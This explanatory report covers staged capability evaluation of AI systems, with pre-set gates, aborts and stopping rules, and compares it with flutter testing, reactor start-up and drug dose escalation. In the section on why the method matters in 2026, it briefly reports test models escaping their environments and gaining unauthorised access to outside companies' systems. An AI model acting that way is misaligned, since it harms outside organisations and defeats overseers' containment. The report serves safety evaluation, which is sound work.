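# Staged capability evaluation of AI systems with pre-set stopping criteria

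## What a staged capability evaluation is

In a staged capability evaluation, evaluators test an AI system in planned steps and move to the next step only if the results so far meet criteria they wrote down beforehand. A step might add more training, harder tasks, more software tools or wider access to other computers. The method makes most sense when the ability being tested could hurt people, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Test pilots do something similar when they extend a new aircraft's speed range a little at a time.

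For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, runs simulated networks (cyber ranges) for AI systems to attack. The Last Ones is a corporate network that takes 32 successive moves to defeat, and Cooling Tower is an industrial control system that takes seven. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at the corporate network and 3 of 10 at the industrial one.

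Suppose an evaluator has to find out whether a successor model can manage an even longer attack. A staged evaluation starts with short puzzles on an isolated machine, then moves to longer puzzles, part of the range, and finally the whole range. Before each stage, the evaluator writes down a forecast and a limit. This is slower than giving the model every tool and a generous time limit from the start, but nobody yet knows how capable the model is, and engineers designed the range's containment for weaker models. If the model turned out to be far more capable than expected, an evaluator who began with the full test would find out during a run in which the model could do damage.

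### Ability and inclination

A capability evaluation measures what AI systems "can and cannot do" (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). The ability tested might be legal reasoning or arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls tests of dangerous knowledge or skills harmful capability evaluations.

Capability evaluations vary in how much effort they take and how closely they approximate real harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes a low-effort kind that compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. A more demanding kind tests for a skill that experts think stands between an attacker and success. The most realistic kind simulates a large part of the attack from end to end, as a cyber range does. Evaluators can proceed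 in roughly this order, though the Forum notes that developers sometimes run the different kinds in parallel.

A score on such a test is a lower bound on what the system can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system that completes a task has proven the ability, but one that fails may have the ability too if the evaluators didn't find the right way to elicit it.

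A test of inclination, or propensity, measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives the simplest illustration of the difference: a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show that the two also need different mathematics. For an ability, the standard model puts the chance of success at

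P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition between failing and succeeding, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. An inclination can fail in both directions, so they multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the inclination, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30, and a 1% chance of 500. On average the options pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of 500 and an overcautious one takes the certain 10, even though both may be able to calculate these averages.

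*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that evaluators need to measure both a system's abilities and its inclinations to judge a hazard, since a dangerous ability does harm only if somebody, or the system itself, uses it. In a cyber evaluation, the safety of the test itself depends on whether the model could break out of the test range and whether it would try. An evaluator who has measured neither can only guess whether the next run will be safe.

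### Models, checkpoints and agents

Most of these systems are built around large language models. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Evaluators can test a checkpoint before training ends, and developers can return to it if something goes wrong.

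A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that carries out the actions specified in the text, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results so the model can choose its next action. The things the model can use this way are its tools. An agent's output is therefore a chain of decisions, tool calls and changes to its surroundings, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) observes, whereas an older benchmark would have recorded a single answer.

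Ordinary software that fails a test case stays broken until a programmer fixes it, but an agent that fails can plan again within the same run, try another tool, or hand part of the job to another agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes this as an optimisation process in which evaluators set a goal and leave the method open, putting pressure on the agent to find a route that works, including routes the evaluators never thought of.

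An AI system's ability can also grow after training has ended. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists changes that call for fresh testing, including new tools such as web search, further training for a special field, and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A step can therefore be a new checkpoint or an old checkpoint that has been given a web browser.

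### What evaluators ask before each step

Before evaluators allow a step, they review earlier results, predict the next result with a model, and check whether they can undo the step if the prediction is wrong.

Earlier results help to the extent that they come from a similar system doing similar work. The AI Security Institute found that performance can differ greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how a system will do in the others. Before starting the 32-move attack, an evaluator would want results on each type of skill the attack requires, from this model or a closely related one.

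The predictive model can be as simple as a line fitted to past scores. It gives a numerical forecast that can be checked against the next result. The institute's own estimates show that such lines can quickly become outdated. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the faster by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. An evaluator who had used the first estimate to plan a year of steps would have made every step too large.

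Whether a step can be undone depends largely on where its effects end up. Developers can discard a bad checkpoint and evaluators can wipe a test machine, but neither can recall data that an agent has sent to a stranger's server. Lu draws the line at the evaluator's control, since shutting down an agent stops what is still inside that boundary but may not repair a change to somebody else's system.

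When the answer to one question is weak, the answers to the others have to be stronger. If p is the chance that a step goes badly in a way the evaluators did not predict, and L is the harm they could not reverse if it did, the expected harm is p × L. Good earlier results and a good forecast reduce p, while isolation and the ability to go back reduce L. If the evaluators will accept an expected harm of at most c, p can be no more than c/L. For an agent on a sealed machine that they will wipe afterwards, L is close to zero and a rough forecast is enough. For the same agent on the open internet, L might be a hundred or a thousand times larger, so they need a forecast good enough to make p smaller by the same factor. Evaluators rarely know these numbers precisely, but the formula still implies that they should have the most evidence before the steps they can't reverse.

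This trading has limits. The forecast is built on earlier results, so if those understate the model's ability (because the evaluators prompted it badly, say), the forecast will too, and agreement between them is very weak evidence that either is right. Recoverability also depends on a guess about ability, namely that the model cannot break out of its containment. And the Frontier Model Forum, discussing systems already in use, warns that being able to reverse a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that build up gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. The same surely holds for a test.

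### Gates, aborts and stopping rules

"Stopping the test" can mean several things, which evaluators need to keep apart.

A gate is the decision point between two steps. After a run, the evaluators compare the scores with criteria they fixed before seeing any results, then go on, hold or go back. Fixing the criteria early protects the decision from wishful thinking, and some developers register their methods and scoring rules in advance. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a rigid plan can do harm, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only once it is running. This worry is reasonable for the tasks but less so for the pass mark, since evaluators can drop a broken task and say so without changing the score required to proceed.

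An abort ends a run while the agent is still working, and is triggered by an event rather than a score. Lu says activity must stop if it could affect real people or systems outside the test, if it exceeds agreed limits, or if the evaluators can no longer monitor it properly. Misbehaviour alone need not trigger an abort, because evaluators may want to observe an expected failure in a well-contained environment. People can decide to abort a run, as AI Security Institute researchers did when they halted a test of an Anthropic model after around an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. But participants in a workshop of the US standards agency NIST warned that agent failures could happen too fast for human responders, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which is a reason to make some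 aborts automatic.

A stopping rule is a statistical rule that sets how many attempts evaluators need before they can draw a conclusion. The cyber range results are based on ten attempts, which is a small sample. A model with a 25% chance of succeeding on each attempt will fail all ten in roughly 6% of such tests, and an evaluator who sees only those failures might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

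Mixing these up makes the results unreliable. If evaluators add attempts whenever the score lands on the wrong side of a gate, the score will eventually cross it by chance. If they record an aborted run as a failed attempt, the model's measured ability drops just when it has done something alarming.

### Testing is not release

Staged release is also incremental. Australia's cyber security agency advises organisations to deploy agents progressively and to give them more autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows (ASD, 2026). The logic is much the same, but different people bear the risk. Customers and the public use a system in staged release while its operators are still learning about it, whereas a staged evaluation is supposed to expose only the evaluators, who have agreed to it.

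In practice, developers overlap the two. The Frontier Model Forum describes limited deployments to trusted partners or small groups of users while in-house evaluation continues, provided early indicators suggest minimal risk. Such a deployment can reveal things that laboratory tests would not, but it belongs late in the sequence because it puts outsiders at risk too.

### Why the method matters in 2026

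A capability test can put outsiders at risk as well as the testers. In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI evaluation got out of their environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such events look rare per run. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, The Indian Express reported, or about one run in 47,000. Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments. But at that rate, a developer that does well over a hundred thousand runs should expect such an event, and the rate may be different for the next model.

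Official guidance has moved in the same direction. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include a structured risk assessment before an evaluation begins, and leadership should be satisfied before the evaluation starts or resumes. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives secure evaluation infrastructure its own heading among its research priorities.

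The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers, and a worrying or surprising result in a quick automated tier triggers a slower one with more human effort. The light tier takes one to two weeks including reporting, the standard tier another one to two, and the most thorough tier several weeks. Completing all the tiers in turn could take a month or more, and by then the developer may well have trained a new checkpoint or connected a new tool. Some developers are trying to address this by testing a checkpoint close to the final model, then using automated measures to confirm that the two don't differ too much. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

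Test suites also become less useful as models improve. The longest task in the institute's cyber time-horizon suite takes a human expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and the newest models now succeed on the longest tasks nearly every time.

Staging partly solves this problem. After a change to the model, evaluators can repeat the light early tests and run the heavy ones only when a result departs from the forecast or the next step would carry more risk. This saves time only if the light tests predict reasonably well what the heavy ones would find. The institute says it is an open scientific question whether they do. The main concern is a false negative in a light test, because the model would then move on to the next step.

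## How aircraft, reactors and new drugs are tested in steps

Flight-test crews, reactor operators and cancer doctors all approach dangerous limits in small steps. Each group watches a quantity that should change before conditions become dangerous, but how early and how reliably it changes varies a good deal.

### Flying faster in small steps

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads at which it can fly safely. In envelope expansion, test crews begin well inside this range and work outwards. One danger near the upper speed limit is flutter, a vibration that can break an aircraft apart. It grows because the passing air adds energy to a wing or tail faster than the structure can get rid of it. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reports that before the first formal flutter test in 1935, crews flew a new design to its maximum speed and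 watched what happened.

The warning sign is a loss of damping. A wing that gets a knock in flight vibrates for a while, and below the flutter speed the vibration dies away. If it starts with size A and has frequency ω, its size after a time t is

A · e^(−ζωt),

where ζ is the damping ratio. At ζ = 0 the vibration never dies away, and below zero it grows. Engineers can read ζ from a recording. If each swing reaches 80% of the height of the one before, ζ is about ln(1/0.8)/2π, or 3.6%.

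At each test point, the crew holds a steady speed, shakes the structure, measures the damping and plots it against speed. Suppose the damping ratio is 4% at 300 knots, 3% at 330 and 2% at 360. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 420 knots and predicts 1.5% at 375. If the crew is willing to fly at 1.5%, it goes to 375 next and compares the measurement with the forecast. It stops well before 420. *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001) calls this the most common approach, and *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements* (Kim, 2026) describes it as still typical when manufacturers certify an aircraft. The F-14 fighter needed 489 separate shaking runs to clear its basic envelope.

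Kehoe calls the extrapolation questionable because damping may not fall in a straight line. He describes a test of a KC-135 tanker with new wingtips in which damping fell gradually and the crew stopped in time. In another of his examples, an F-16 carrying a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks had mild, self-limiting flutter, so its crew could safely fly to the speed at which damping reached zero, which extrapolation had predicted closely. But Stringham and Lenk (1958), in *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, reported one case in which extrapolation predicted flutter and another in which they could make no valid extrapolation. Kehoe doubts that the method would catch a sudden drop in damping between two test points. He considers the acceleration from one point to the next the most critical part of the test, because engineers then have only the raw sensor traces and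 their own experience to guide them.

In one flight test, damping trends predicted a wing's flutter speed reliably only once the wing was fairly close to that speed. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, analysed data from an 18-inch wing that NASA mounted on an F-15 and deliberately flew faster and faster until it fluttered and broke up at about 460 knots. Below 350 knots, the predictions from damping trends were scattered, and some were not valid speeds. Above 350 knots, they converged on the correct speed, because damping showed no sign of trouble until the wing reached about three quarters of its flutter speed. A method that combined the measurements with a mathematical model of the wing gave a cautious estimate from the first test points, but later points did not improve it. Lind suggests relying on the model-based method at low speeds and on the damping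 trend near flutter speed. However, this was one small wing, and a crew can't know in advance that its own aircraft will give as much warning.

A crew can also miss flutter by shaking the aircraft too gently. In a 1950s test that Kehoe describes, pilots pulsed the rudder and found no flutter. Small rockets fixed to the aircraft then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower.

In a flutter test, the pilot returns to safe flight by slowing down. US military crews have a standard radio call for stopping, "knock it off", which anyone taking part can make if they see a danger or lose track of what is going on. Everyone then stops manoeuvring and returns to safe flight, and they leave any argument about whether the call was necessary until after landing. During a flutter test, the call may well come from an engineer watching the sensor readings in a control room. It can help only if the vibration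 grows slowly enough for someone to speak and the pilot to react.

In *Stage Three*, Bingelis (1989) advises amateur builders to test for flutter one control at a time, raising the speed by about 5 mph between tests. They should strike the stick only after the nose has started to rise and the aircraft is losing speed, in case flutter starts. He also tells them to wear a parachute.

### Bringing a reactor to criticality

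A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, every chain eventually dies out, but a steady source of new neutrons keeps the reactor ticking over. Each source neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on, so the total is

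M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.9, each source neutron leads to ten neutrons in total, and at k = 0.99, to a hundred. At k = 1, the total grows without limit and the reaction sustains itself, which physicists call criticality.

A detector's count rate rises with M, and it rises so steeply near criticality that a graph of the counts makes it hard to predict where the reactor will become critical. Operators therefore plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero at criticality. They rarely know the strength of the neutron source, so they usually divide the initial count rate by the current one, as described in *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook.

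Suppose a reactor gives 100 counts a second with 40 fuel elements and 200 with 50. Then 1/M has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero at 60 elements. The operator adds five more, half of the remaining ten, and predicts that 1/M will be 0.25 and the count rate 400. If the count rate is 400, the forecast of 60 stands. If it is 500, 1/M is 0.2 and the new line reaches zero at about 58, which the operator learns with about three elements still to go. Even half is a large step, and the procedure in a student laboratory manual from a Budapest university, BME (2020), is to add only a small fraction of the predicted amount each time.

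Operators also have to wait after each step, because the neutron population takes a minute or two to settle, and longer close to criticality. If they take the reading too early, the count will be too low and they will overestimate how far the reactor is from criticality.

Early extrapolations can be badly wrong. The Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993) works through an example in which a reactor's control rods are withdrawn two inches at a time, and uses the count rates to find criticality at about 13 inches. But extrapolating from only the first two readings, 50 counts a second with the rods fully in and 55 at two inches, predicts criticality at 22 inches. An operator who relied on this forecast and pulled the rods halfway there, as a cautious second step, would have been at 11 or 12 inches, almost at criticality. The third reading moves the forecast to 13 inches, and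 later readings change it little.

Enrico Fermi's team used this method in Chicago in late 1942 to build the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field. They added one layer at a time. Each night they put a piece of indium foil near the centre, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gives the results. The foil's activity rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. A bigger pile gives a higher reading anyway, as Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, explains, so Fermi corrected for size by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity. This figure plays the part of 1/M:

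| Layer | Radius² ÷ activity |
|---|---|
| 15 | 390 |
| 29 | 229 |
| 33 | 178 |
| 47 | 52 |
| 51 | 25 |
| 54 | 9.5 |

The curve reaches zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped building at layer 57. In this case, extrapolating from early measurements gave an error in the safe direction, because it put criticality too early. A straight line through the points for layers 29 and 33 would have put it at layer 47.

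The design calculations had erred in the other direction. Earlier experiments had slightly underrated the materials, and the pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates. Builders who trusted the plans and took no measurements would have passed the critical size without realising it. Fermi's team foresaw that the pile would become critical early, and well before layer 56 they inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Any single strip was enough to keep the pile below critical.

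On 2 December they took the strips out, leaving one control rod, which the physicist George Weil pulled out in stages. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) reports that after the first pull Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the recording pen would level off, and a few minutes later it levelled off there. By that account, he correctly predicted every movement of the pen that morning. In the afternoon he announced that the next pull would be the last and that the pen would keep climbing, and it did. The story relies on the recollections of people who had just seen a triumph, so "every movement" may be an exaggeration, but the foil readings in Fermi's report support the account.

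The team had several ways to stop the reaction. One safety rod would drop in automatically if the neutron count passed a set level, and it did so before lunch because someone had set the level too low. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, a man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding another rod, and three others waited above the pile to pour a cadmium solution over it. The team also had time to react. With every absorber removed, the multiplication factor k was only about 1.0006. A small share of the neutrons in a chain reaction emerge late, and so close to criticality this delay slowed the reaction enough that it took about a minute to double. Even so, the pile had no shielding or cooling and stood in the middle of a city, and the US government's own historians later called the experiment a gamble.

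### Raising the dose of a new drug

Doctors testing a new cancer drug in people for the first time expect it to be toxic. They look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, assuming that a higher dose does more good. They have no warning sign as dependable as 1/M is for a reactor, so they count the patients who have a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a side effect severe enough to rule out a higher dose.

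The traditional procedure for raising doses in a drug trial is the "3+3" rule. Doctors give three patients the same dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose is raised only if none of those three is affected. If two or more patients at a dose are affected, doctors stop raising the dose and return to a lower one.

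Let p be the true chance that a patient suffers such a toxicity at a given dose. The chance that none of the first three does is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one does is 3p(1 − p)², and the trial then escalates only if the next three are all unaffected, which has probability (1 − p)³. Adding the two routes gives

P(escalate) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

| True toxicity p | Chance of escalating |
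|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

When a dose harms half the people who take it, about one trial in six still goes on to a higher one. The rule can also stop a trial too early. A trial that has to climb through five doses, each harming only 10% of patients, gets past all five just 61% of the time (0.906⁵). Otherwise it settles on a dose that is probably too weak. Groups of three and six are too small to do much better, and the rule ignores the results from every dose except the current one.

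John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method in 1990 to use information that earlier trial designs discarded. Before the trial, doctors guess the rate of serious toxic reactions at each dose and choose a target rate, often between 20% and 33%. After each patient or small group, a statistician refits a curve to all the results so far, and the next patient or group gets the dose whose estimated rate is nearest the target.

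Suppose the guesses for five doses are 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, and the target is 25%. One simple model raises every guess to the same power a, and the statistician finds the a that best fits the data. Three patients at each of the two lowest doses have no serious toxicities, but two of three at the third dose do. Under the 3+3 rule, the dose would be lowered immediately. The best fit is a ≈ 0.75, which puts the toxicity of the first four doses at about 10%, 18%, 30% and 45%. The third dose is still nearest to 25%, so the next patient gets it too.

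Whether that is wise depends on how accurate the assumed curve is. The raw toxicity rate at the third dose was 67%, but the model's estimate was 30%, because six patients at lower doses were fine and the model assumes that toxicity rises with dose in a particular way. If that assumption is right, the method has avoided abandoning a useful dose because of bad luck with two patients. If toxicity instead jumps between the second and third doses, another patient may be injured before the estimate is corrected. The original version of the method could also start in the middle of the dose range and skip doses on the way up. Later versions usually start at the lowest dose and forbid skipping, and many add a rule that stops the trial if toxicity looks too high.

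### When the earlier evidence came from the wrong system

In March 2006 six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by stimulating certain immune cells. The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram, 500 times as much. Within 90 minutes all six men had a violent inflammatory reaction, and within 16 hours they were critically ill with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but one lost fingers and toes.

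The monkey tests were misleading. The antibody binds to a molecule called CD28, and researchers later found that one type of immune cell carries it in humans but not in the monkeys the company had used. A bigger safety factor would have helped only by luck, because those monkeys could not have had the human reaction at any dose.

The trial's schedule made the harm worse, because staff began the infusions about ten minutes apart and had dosed most of the group before the first man fell ill. A British expert group later recommended giving such drugs to one person first and waiting before dosing anyone else. It also recommended that developers of high-risk drugs base the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans. They had usually based it on the largest amount that seemed safe in animals.

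Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because the physicists' model left out a reaction. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses readily, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as almost inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and release another neutron, so the lithium-7 also supplied fuel for the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

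The United States had already detonated a large hydrogen device in 1952, but its main fuel was liquid deuterium, with no lithium, so that test could not have exposed the mistake. Bravo also could not have been detonated a little at a time. By contrast, a reactor crew whose theory left something out would see the neutron counts drift away from the forecast and could stop adding fuel, as the Chicago team did when its pile turned out more reactive than planned.

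### Could AI developers test like pilots?

In both the Chicago pile and the better flutter tests, the crews knew which variable led towards danger (fuel or airspeed) and could change it by small amounts. They had a theory linking it to something measurable, and had tested that theory where mistakes would do little harm. Fermi's group, for example, had built some thirty smaller piles that could not go critical. The crews in both cases could also reverse a change. Cancer trials meet each of these conditions less well, because patients differ, the shape of the dose curve is partly a guess, and doctors can withhold the next dose but can't take back the last one. Researchers disagree about whether any comparable theory exists for AI systems.

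In *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, proposes that AI developers borrow the stepwise method of flight testing. They would start testing a system where they have most confidence in its design, then move to more demanding conditions one step at a time. The results would set limits on where people may use the system, and software could enforce those limits or at least warn an operator who crosses them. His main reason is that military aviation has spent some 120 years learning how far a new technology can be pushed, through accidents that killed many people. He thinks AI developers can adopt much of that discipline without repeating them.

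O'Connor concedes that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and that it may keep changing if the system keeps learning. The same input can also lead to different outputs for reasons nobody can see, so a system may misbehave well inside its supposed limits. He says nobody yet knows whether this unpredictability is inherent to AI or whether the field just lacks good instruments or enough years of practice. Better instruments and more practice would eventually give evaluators something like a damping curve, but if the unpredictability is inherent, small steps will limit the size of each surprise without making the next one easier to foresee. He is hopeful, and points out that doctors have learned a lot about the human body despite its complexity. He also admits that software companies tolerate far more risk than flight testers do, because they can fix a program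 quickly and software failures had rarely killed anyone when he wrote.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says the service's existing test procedures have worked well for most weapon systems over 70 years but fail when applied to AI. Traditionally, engineers check that an aircraft meets its specifications, then crews try it in realistic missions, and testing largely ends once the aircraft can do everything it was bought for. But an AI model in service will meet conditions that its training data did not cover, and its developers will keep retraining it. The study therefore calls for monitoring and testing to continue for as long as the system is in use.

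This criticism applies more to the idea of a finished product than to testing in small steps, and O'Connor also wants developers to keep retesting their limits. But it adds to the testing his proposal requires. An air force that has cleared one F-16 configuration can fly it for years, while an AI developer may have to repeat at least some of the steps each time it retrains the model.

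## Choosing the steps and setting the gates between them

An AI evaluator can choose which quantity to increase at each step, unlike a flutter crew, which raises the airspeed, or a reactor operator, who adds fuel. The options include several quantities: effective compute, training progress, task difficulty, tools and network access, running time, the number of agents and the number of users. Some of these change the model and others change only what it has the opportunity to do, so the choice affects both what a step can reveal and how hard it is to reverse.

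The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list. It calls for developers to run light evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses when answering, or what the model can reach and do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes the passage.

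### What an evaluator can increase

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ operations using it counts as 2 × 10²⁵. Developers decide how much compute to use before training, so they can place the gates in advance. They can also plot earlier models' scores against effective compute. But two models with the same effective compute can differ in ability. OpenAI notes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, that advances in reasoning can bring out new abilities with less training than before. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed basing shared capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although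 its chief scientist concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their perplexity values.

Evaluators can also divide a single training run into steps by testing its checkpoints. *How we measure alignment* says that OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses the trend when deciding whether to continue, change or pause the run. But an unfinished model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. A checkpoint that has not learned to follow instructions or use tools will do badly as an agent whatever it knows about computer networks. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required at least basic fine-tuning in both skills before an evaluation.

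Raising the difficulty of the tasks is usually the step that takes the least effort. Evaluators can do it on an isolated machine and go back to easier tasks at any time. Unlike the other steps, it doesn't give the model any new ability, and evaluators only learn more about what the model could already do. That is a good reason to take this step before adding anything that lets the model act on its abilities.

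Tools and network access change what the model can act on. Evaluators can add tools one at a time, starting with a program that only reads files, and can remove them just as easily. They can also cut off network access, but they can't recall anything the model has already sent.

Running an agent for longer and running more agents both increase the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of producing at least one success. In this simple model, it makes no difference whether one agent makes all hundred attempts or a hundred agents make one each. In practice, agents that can exchange messages may do better than the formula implies, because one can build on another's discovery. The effect of a longer time limit is therefore easier to reason about than the effect of more agents, and evaluators should probably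 raise the time limit first.

Giving more users access to a model brings more varied requests and makes rare behaviour visible. Suppose the model does something dangerous in one conversation in 50,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 2% chance of showing it, whereas half a million conversations should contain about ten cases. Those cases affect outsiders, so this step belongs near the end of the sequence.

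### One change at a time

Suppose an old checkpoint scores 30 on a cyber test without a web browser. The evaluators bring in a new checkpoint and a browser together, expecting about 45, and the score is 65. They don't know whether the training or the browser caused the surprise. To find out, they have to fill in the two missing combinations:

| | Without browser | With browser |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 30 | 35 |
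| New checkpoint | 40 | 65 |

The training alone adds 10 points and the browser alone adds 5, which together would give 45. The other 20 come from the combination. Perhaps the new checkpoint can use technical documentation that the old one couldn't. Removing the browser brings the score back to 40. But if the new checkpoint had scored 60 without the browser, removing the browser would have lowered the score by only 5 points, and the developer would have had to go back to the old checkpoint. Evaluators who had seen only the scores of 30 and 65 couldn't have told which response was right.

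Changing one thing at a time does not make the combined effect easier to predict. An evaluator who had accurately measured the browser's effect on the old, weaker checkpoint would still have expected 45 from giving it to the new one. Evaluators therefore have to estimate each tool's effect again after any substantial training, because a tool that was a small step before the training may be a large one after it.

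In a staged evaluation, the most informative combination of factors (the strongest model with every tool) is also the most dangerous, so evaluators aim to learn a good deal before reaching it. Experimenters in other fields often prefer to vary several factors at once, because a well-chosen set of combinations reveals how the factors interact and needs fewer trials. This suits a crop trial, where no combination of fertiliser and seed is likely to hurt anyone, and evaluators can use such designs among the weaker combinations. Seven factors with two levels each have 128 combinations, but raising them one at a time from the lowest setting to the highest takes only seven steps.

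### How far apart to place the gates

The first company policies spaced tests mainly by effective compute. OpenAI's December 2023 draft framework called for evaluations at every increase of more than 2x. Anthropic's 2023 policy used 4x, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for 6x. The table shows where the gates would fall at these intervals in a run that grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, if the developer has tested at the start and algorithms stay the same.

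| Interval | Gates on the way | Where they fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 | 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 4x | 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 6x | 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ |

The 4x and 6x policies both give a single gate over this range, but they differ over a longer one. Growth from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ would give six gates at 2x, three at 4x and two at 6x. A developer would also want a test at the end of the run, wherever the last gate falls.

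One objection to wide intervals is that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, emerged within about a 5x increase in compute. If a dangerous ability rose as quickly, would any gate catch it on the way up? Assume that the rise is equally likely to begin at any point between two gates on a logarithmic scale. With gates 6x apart, the chance that a 5x rise fits entirely between them is

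1 − ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 10%.

With 4x intervals at least one gate always falls within the rise, and with 2x intervals at least two do.

One gate during the rise may not be enough, though. If it comes early, the score will have barely moved, and the evaluators will approve another 4x step that takes the model through the rest of the rise. Two readings during the rise give them some chance of noticing that the score is climbing faster. This favours the 2x interval, but an ability that appeared within a 1.5x increase could still emerge entirely between two gates. Researchers disagree about how often abilities emerge so suddenly and whether a better choice of measure would give earlier warning.

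A developer can also make the next step smaller once there is reason to worry. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In effect, OpenAI had to pass a gate on the smaller runs before starting the large one.

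### What replaced the compute intervals

By December 2025, most of the large developers had moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no compute interval. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier, significant changes to how people can use an existing model, and minor updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. If forecasts suggest a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI says it will choose a suitable checkpoint to test during development.

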